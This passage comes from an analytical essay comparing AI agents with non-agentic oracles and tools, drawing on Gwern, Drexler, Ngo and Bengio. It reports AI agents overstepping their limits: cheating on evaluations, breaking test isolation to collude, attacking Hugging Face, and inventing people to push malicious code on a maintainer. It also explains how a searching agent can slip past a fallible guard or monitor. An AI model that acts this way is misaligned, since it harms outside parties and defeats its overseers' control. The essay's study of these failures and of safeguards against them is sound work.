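The most serious cases involve models that were much more capable. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard loop. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they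 count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, so the model's frequent loophole-seeking prevented METR from measuring how capable it was.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

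Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. This is the case in the bottom row of the table above, where a loop that keeps running can end only with a trick. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make their own task fail, because the results would help the others. The loop doesn't explain this, since an agent that searched only for its own success would have no reason to do it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their peers, which must have come from the models, not the scaffold.

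Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident on 28 July, during tests in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

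Some of these runs also had a faulty prompt that implied the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The testers had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

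METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This list can't show how often such incidents happen, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The incidents also don't show what a scaffold does by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models to achieve results before anyone put them in these loops, and Thaman's DeepSeek comparison suggests that such training can matter a great deal. In the same loop, a model trained only to predict text might have repeated itself uselessly, or it might have predicted quite accurately what a determined hacker would type next.

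### An agent that searches against its guard

A non-agentic predictor could instead check the actions of an agent that someone else built, as LawZero's guardrail would. The predictor has no goals, but the agent does and chooses among the actions the predictor allows.

Let $h(a)$ be the true risk of action $a$ and $e(a)$ the error in the guard's estimate of it. The action passes if

$$h(a) + e(a) < \tau$$

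where $\tau$ is the highest estimate the scaffold allows. An action can pass because its true risk is low, or because the guard badly underestimates a high one. If dangerous shortcuts earn the agent a better score than honest work, the best-scoring action that passes will often be one the guard has misjudged. The agent doesn't need to know that the guard exists for this to happen. It only needs to keep proposing actions until one goes through.

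Suppose the guard blocks 99% of harmful actions, and its errors are independent.

| Harmful actions the agent can try | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

In practice, a guard's errors are correlated. A guard that blocks one action will probably block close copies of it, so 200 similar proposals are less dangerous than the table suggests. But if the agent finds a kind of action that the guard consistently allows by mistake, the agent can keep using it.

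Under the bank rules, a guard that checks each transfer separately against the $1,000 cap will block a transfer of $2,000 but allow two of $1,000. A good predictor could recognise the pair as a violation, but only if the scaffold queries it about the whole sequence rather than one command at a time.

The failure can happen even when the guard is honest. The predictor can give its best estimate on every question, and the agent can still end up with the estimates that are wrong. But an honest guard is better than one with its own goals, which might deliberately help the agent.

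Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence on how many bad actions a guard might miss. They had language models read complete records of cheating agents and try to identify the cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects, depending on the monitor and the type of task. In one case, the monitor accepted the agent's claim that its change preserved compatibility with older code. These agents were not choosing their actions to get past a monitor, so detection rates might well be lower against agents that were.

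*From AGI to ASI* gives a general reason to expect this. People design automated evaluators mainly around behaviour they anticipate, so a strong search can find behaviours that the evaluator hardly detects. The paper also describes a more encouraging experiment by Paglieri and colleagues. Agents at a simulated mathematics conference discovered a bug in the proof checker that let them swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some agents then denounced the cheating without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but an AI monitor with a broad brief may notice tricks that its designers never thought of.

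### Loops that people can read and limit

Defenders of oracles and predictors can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a scaffold is ordinary code, whereas developers can't easily see a search that happens inside a neural network. A scaffold's operators can read it, record every command, remove tools and limit the number of attempts. If the scaffold stops at the first blocked action and calls a person, the agent can't keep trying harmful actions until one gets past a guard that misses 1% of them.

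Limits of this kind have reduced cheating in experiments. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to end the task by reporting that it was faulty. On the software projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Thaman restricted what agents could reach, which cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing honest success. In one of his tasks, o3 had copied answers from a file meant for the grading program, but it solved the task honestly once it could no longer reach the file.

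When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating almost disappeared, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks, but they could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test.

The reply also depends on someone doing the inspection and repeating it when the model changes. AISI had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was using a purpose-built monitor to watch the agents. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and finer controls on network access. At OpenAI, the agents communicated through an internal service meant to supply them with software. Reading the loop's code would not have revealed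 that channel, because it was in the surrounding systems.

Readers also learn less from the scaffold's code when one of the agent's tools is a general command line. The model can then write and start its own programs, including another loop, which won't appear in the code people inspected.

When a company sells access to an oracle, its customers write the scaffolds. The company can limit how many questions each customer asks and refuse those that openly request an agent's next command. But it can't easily recognise such a request when a customer's program words it as a question of fact.

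## Whether non-agentic designs can compete with agents

Customers put oracles inside agent software because they would rather have a job done than read advice about it. If they always act on that preference, a safe oracle won't protect many people, because most will be using agents instead.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that agents would beat tools both at getting things done and at learning. By contrast, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of limited AI services could do everything a general agent could, so nobody would need to build one.

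The move from chatbots to agents between 2023 and 2026 seems to support Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools. How strongly it supports the argument depends on why the tools lost. A tool might be slower than an agent because a person has to act on its output, or it might be unable to solve some problems at all. It might also be just as good but earn less money.

### Waiting for a person

Gwern's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If a person's part of a job takes a fraction $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most $1/h$ times as fast. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Improving the program can make the firm's trading at most twice as fast as it is now.

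The person's share of the time also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a report takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If an AI cuts the writing to one hour, the review takes up half the time. If a better AI cuts the writing to one minute, the review takes up 98% of the time and becomes the obvious place for the company to look for savings.

Unlike trading, many jobs leave time for a person to review a plan before acting on it. A hospital that changes its booking rules twice a year can wait an afternoon while the manager reads the plan, and a drug company that waits years for a clinical trial can spend a day checking the design.

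A person can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each side is a human working with a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

But chess is about the best case for removing the person, because a chess program has an exact test for winning, and once it plays better than its human partner, the partner has nothing to add. The hospital manager was useful because she knew that patients needed treatment, which the planner's score left out. A reviewer is worth the delay as long as the score is incomplete and the reviewer can spot what is missing. Gwern doubts that reviewers will keep that ability, because people who approve a machine's choices all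 day lose the skill to question them, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, applies the argument to the top of a company. When a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then give the combined AI system a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. But a board that uses only the share price to judge whether its chief executive adds anything will miss whatever the share price doesn't reflect.

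### Learning by choosing what to look at

Gwern also makes the more ambitious claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments learns more from the same effort.

Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a sensor fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If the engineer instead tests at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it takes 10. In general, for an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of tests falls from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

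Gwern finds choices like this at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose which examples to use next, and a search program can choose the design of the network. At the outermost level, a system can try things in the world. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a learner that only has records of random movements may have no successes to learn from, while one that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can make progress. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and superhuman strength by playing against itself.

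He also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so every way a tool can behave is also open to an agent. Write $\Pi$ for the set of available ways of behaving and $V$ for the score. Then

$$\Pi_{\text{tool}} \subset \Pi_{\text{agent}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

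The inequality is correct, but it is about the best possible agent, which training may not find. Gwern acknowledges this, noting that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that the extra flexibility can take a lot of computing power and is harder to build.

A bigger problem is that $V$ is the score rather than what people want, and some of the agent's extra options are loopholes. A hospital planner with access to the patient records can always score at least as well as one without access, but it might do so by altering the records. For the same reason, some of the score that a restricted system gives up may be no loss, as when the MONA model scored lower on loans because it ignored nationality.

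Most of the choices on Gwern's list also have little to do with goals in the world. The engineer's halving procedure picks its own experiments to maximise information about the sensor, yet it is a few lines of code that nobody would call an agent. A program that picks training photos or sets the width of a network is much the same. So the argument shows that a learner limited to a fixed dataset is at a disadvantage, but not that the learner needs goals in the world.

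Large language models then complicated the debate. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler pointed out that these models acquire broad knowledge from stored text, and concluded that "systems can learn without striving and acting". Gwern took a different lesson from GPT-3, an early large language model that was trained only to predict text but was very good at imitating agents.

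Both observations seem right. People learned what the text contains by acting, so the model could learn it without repeating their experiments. This stops working when someone asks about an experiment nobody has run.

Rob Wiblin put this worry to Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview. Bengio answered that making the best prediction from the available data is one problem, and deciding which new data to collect is another. A good predictor can help with the second as well, because it can estimate how much an experiment would teach. If $T$ is the unknown theory, $y$ is the result and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, the expected gain is

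$$H(T) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(T \mid y)\right]$$

If two theories are equally likely, an experiment provides one bit of information when they predict opposite results and none when they predict the same result. A predictor can calculate this for every experiment on a list, and scientists can run the most informative one. On this account, a tool used by people is slower than an agent at science but not necessarily less capable.

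Ranking experiments by how informative they are also leaves a loophole, because the most informative drug trial might give some patients a dangerous dose. Bengio would therefore have the guardrail check each experiment, and he accepts that a system that picks and runs experiments this way has become an agent. He wants to train the agent and its guardrail as one neural network to keep the agent from outsmarting the guardrail.

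Wiblin also wondered whether a predictor would know a lot but do badly at practical tasks, like earlier language models that struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio suggested training it on records of what agents did and what happened next. This might work well, but the predictor would then depend on agents for some of its training data. It would also need retraining, or some equivalent, to learn from what happened after it was used.

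Bengio thinks the finished system could be more capable than current models, because it would have to reason in steps that people can inspect. LawZero hasn't shown this yet. It plans to test on small models whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. Bengio expects the agent version to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford.

### Many services in place of one agent

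Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem. None of these jobs needs every ability, so developers can build a separate service for each one, with limited resources and a limited task. Some services would develop new services, and others would coordinate existing ones. Together, they could do anything a general agent could, which is why Drexler calls the idea comprehensive AI services.

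He expects this arrangement to be safer because engineers can test the parts separately, keep a part fixed once it works, and limit the information each one can access or store. They can also use independent systems to check one another's proposals for flaws.

Drexler also argues that strongly optimising a system for a limited task makes it less dangerous, because time spent modelling anything else is wasted. This is a fair point about schemes for world domination, but it helps less with loopholes, which often take the least effort. For example, the GPU kernel that did no work and left the old answer in memory spent no time on anything outside its task.

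Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. His example is the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Training could produce its own division of labour, and learned divisions often work better than the ones people design. But then nobody may know what each part is doing, and Drexler's safety advantages depend on people knowing that.

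Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo suspects that a service able to do this for any task would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long plans. If it had goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. Drexler treats coordination as one more service, and Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of limited parts too. In that case, their disagreement is again about how well those parts would compete with agents.

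Suppose the hospital has separate services for records, scheduling and messaging, and a coordinator whose task is to reduce the recorded wait. The coordinator tells the records service to change some registration dates, and the records service does so accurately. Every service passes its own tests, because the loophole is in how the coordinator combined the services.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider everything its owner could use, including the tool itself, which is one of the most useful things the owner has. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge. The owner can refuse this recommendation, but a company that already wants to save on staff might accept it.

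Drexler had imagined specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023, he had conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated to build, and that such agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent was worth more than an organised group of agents with limited tasks.

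In 2019 he wrote that general agents would probably arrive unless someone actively prevented it, and he counted agents with limited tasks as services, so it would be unfair to judge him as if he had predicted that nobody would build agents. A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops fits his picture quite well. The better test is whether companies have to hand over whole areas of work to agents with open-ended goals to stay competitive.

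### What companies have bought so far

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Companies' use of agents is still limited and uneven. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that of the 1,719 respondents to the same survey, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

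There is less evidence of profits. In 2026, 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey reported that AI had some effect on company-wide earnings. IT Brief Australia gives 39% for the previous survey, so the share stayed roughly the same while agents spread. Agents may still be profitable, because the question was about AI in general, and a company that already reported a small effect would still count only once if agents made that effect ten times larger. But the figures suggest that companies are buying agents before there is clear evidence that they are profitable.

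Agents also cost more to run, since an agent calls the model repeatedly where a chatbot might answer once. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs are limiting AI use at several companies, though most plan to invest more.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain from agents here. If the slow part of making software is deciding what is worth releasing, writing code faster doesn't help much.

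The best evidence for Gwern's view comes from AI research, where Drexler most expected specialised services to do the work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, its general-purpose model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic rated it with its own models, so the exact number may be unreliable. Even so, a single general model leading about a quarter of the work is closer to what Gwern described than to what Drexler expected.

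None of these figures compares a tool with an agent on the same job. To test this, researchers would have to give some teams a model that only advises and other teams the same model as an agent, then compare the finished work, the time, the cost and any harm discovered later. The scaffold experiments don't make this comparison either. Yu and colleagues' simulated bank tested whether models broke the rules, not how good their work was, and Zhong and colleagues' coding tests compared agents with other agents.

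Agents are clearly faster at work that involves many quick decisions. It is much less clear whether they can do things that a competent person using a tool can't. The spread of agents doesn't settle this, because a company might buy one just to save on wages. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, says that laboratories build agents because their users want them.

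#### The bill for the summer of 2026

Agents have also delayed their developers' work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

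A model that only prints answers could still have given bad ones, but acting outside its authorised scope would have been much harder. These delays therefore result mostly from agency, and a comparison that leaves them out makes agents look better than they are.

These costs probably aren't large enough to change anyone's mind, however. A few weeks' delay is small compared with the revenue developers expect from agents, and a developer whose competitors pause at about the same time doesn't fall far behind. Part of the cost also fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face, and the price of an agent doesn't include that part.

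### Changing the terms of the contest

If tools lose to agents mainly on speed or profit, governments could change the outcome. Gwern expects law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents in some areas, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* drew the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. He argued that for any safe design, a less restricted one will get more done, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles might be a good place. They could supply much of what people want from advanced AI, including advice on building better oracles. He also proposed that a general AI be allowed only to put pixels on a screen, a rule that outside auditors might be able to check.

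Byrnes wrote this in 2019 with low confidence, and later added a note that it has errors and no longer reflects his thinking. He assumed that someone had already worked out how to make an oracle honest. Commenters objected that a person can remain formally in charge and make no difference, and that a company facing a ban on general agents will insist its latest upgrade is still narrow. Both objections still apply.

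He had also hoped that turning an oracle into an agent would be technically difficult, though he admitted the barrier might be low. For language models it turned out to be very low, since a scaffold needs only a short loop. The pixel rule doesn't prevent this either. An auditor can confirm that a company's servers send out only text, but the customer's program can run that text as commands. A rule that prevented this would have to cover customers too, for instance by requiring a person's approval before any program carries out a model's output. It would also have to deal with people who approve everything.

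Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes a different approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these. His proposals include limits on computing power and much stricter legal liability for systems with all three. Liability seems well suited to the problem of costs that fall on outsiders, because it would make developers pay for them, but it would do less about a harm too large for any company to pay for.

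*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that favouring tools could backfire. It predicts that restricting agents while promoting language models as tools would not stop people from building agents. By then the tools would have become very good planners, and the first serious agents could use all that ability at once. It suggests that one possible conclusion is to speed up research on agents and slow down the planning tools. That would be a strange gamble, because it gives up time for safety work in order to face the danger while it is smaller. It is a good idea only if the restrictions are bound to fail.

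Bengio wants to make the safe design competitive. He told 80,000 Hours that companies take risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, and that most would adopt a method that let them be both. "Depending on the cost," replied Wiblin, the interviewer. Bengio added that governments would also find it easier to demand safety if someone had shown that a safe system could do the job.

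Bengio expects an agent built on Scientist AI to cost about as much as current models, because it would use the same kinds of network and much the same data. He agreed that a developer would need roughly twice the computing power to build a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks, since it would have to train two models. A company that took on this expense while its rivals didn't would be at a disadvantage, which is partly why Bengio also wants a treaty in which countries agree to build advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate one another, and to share the benefits.
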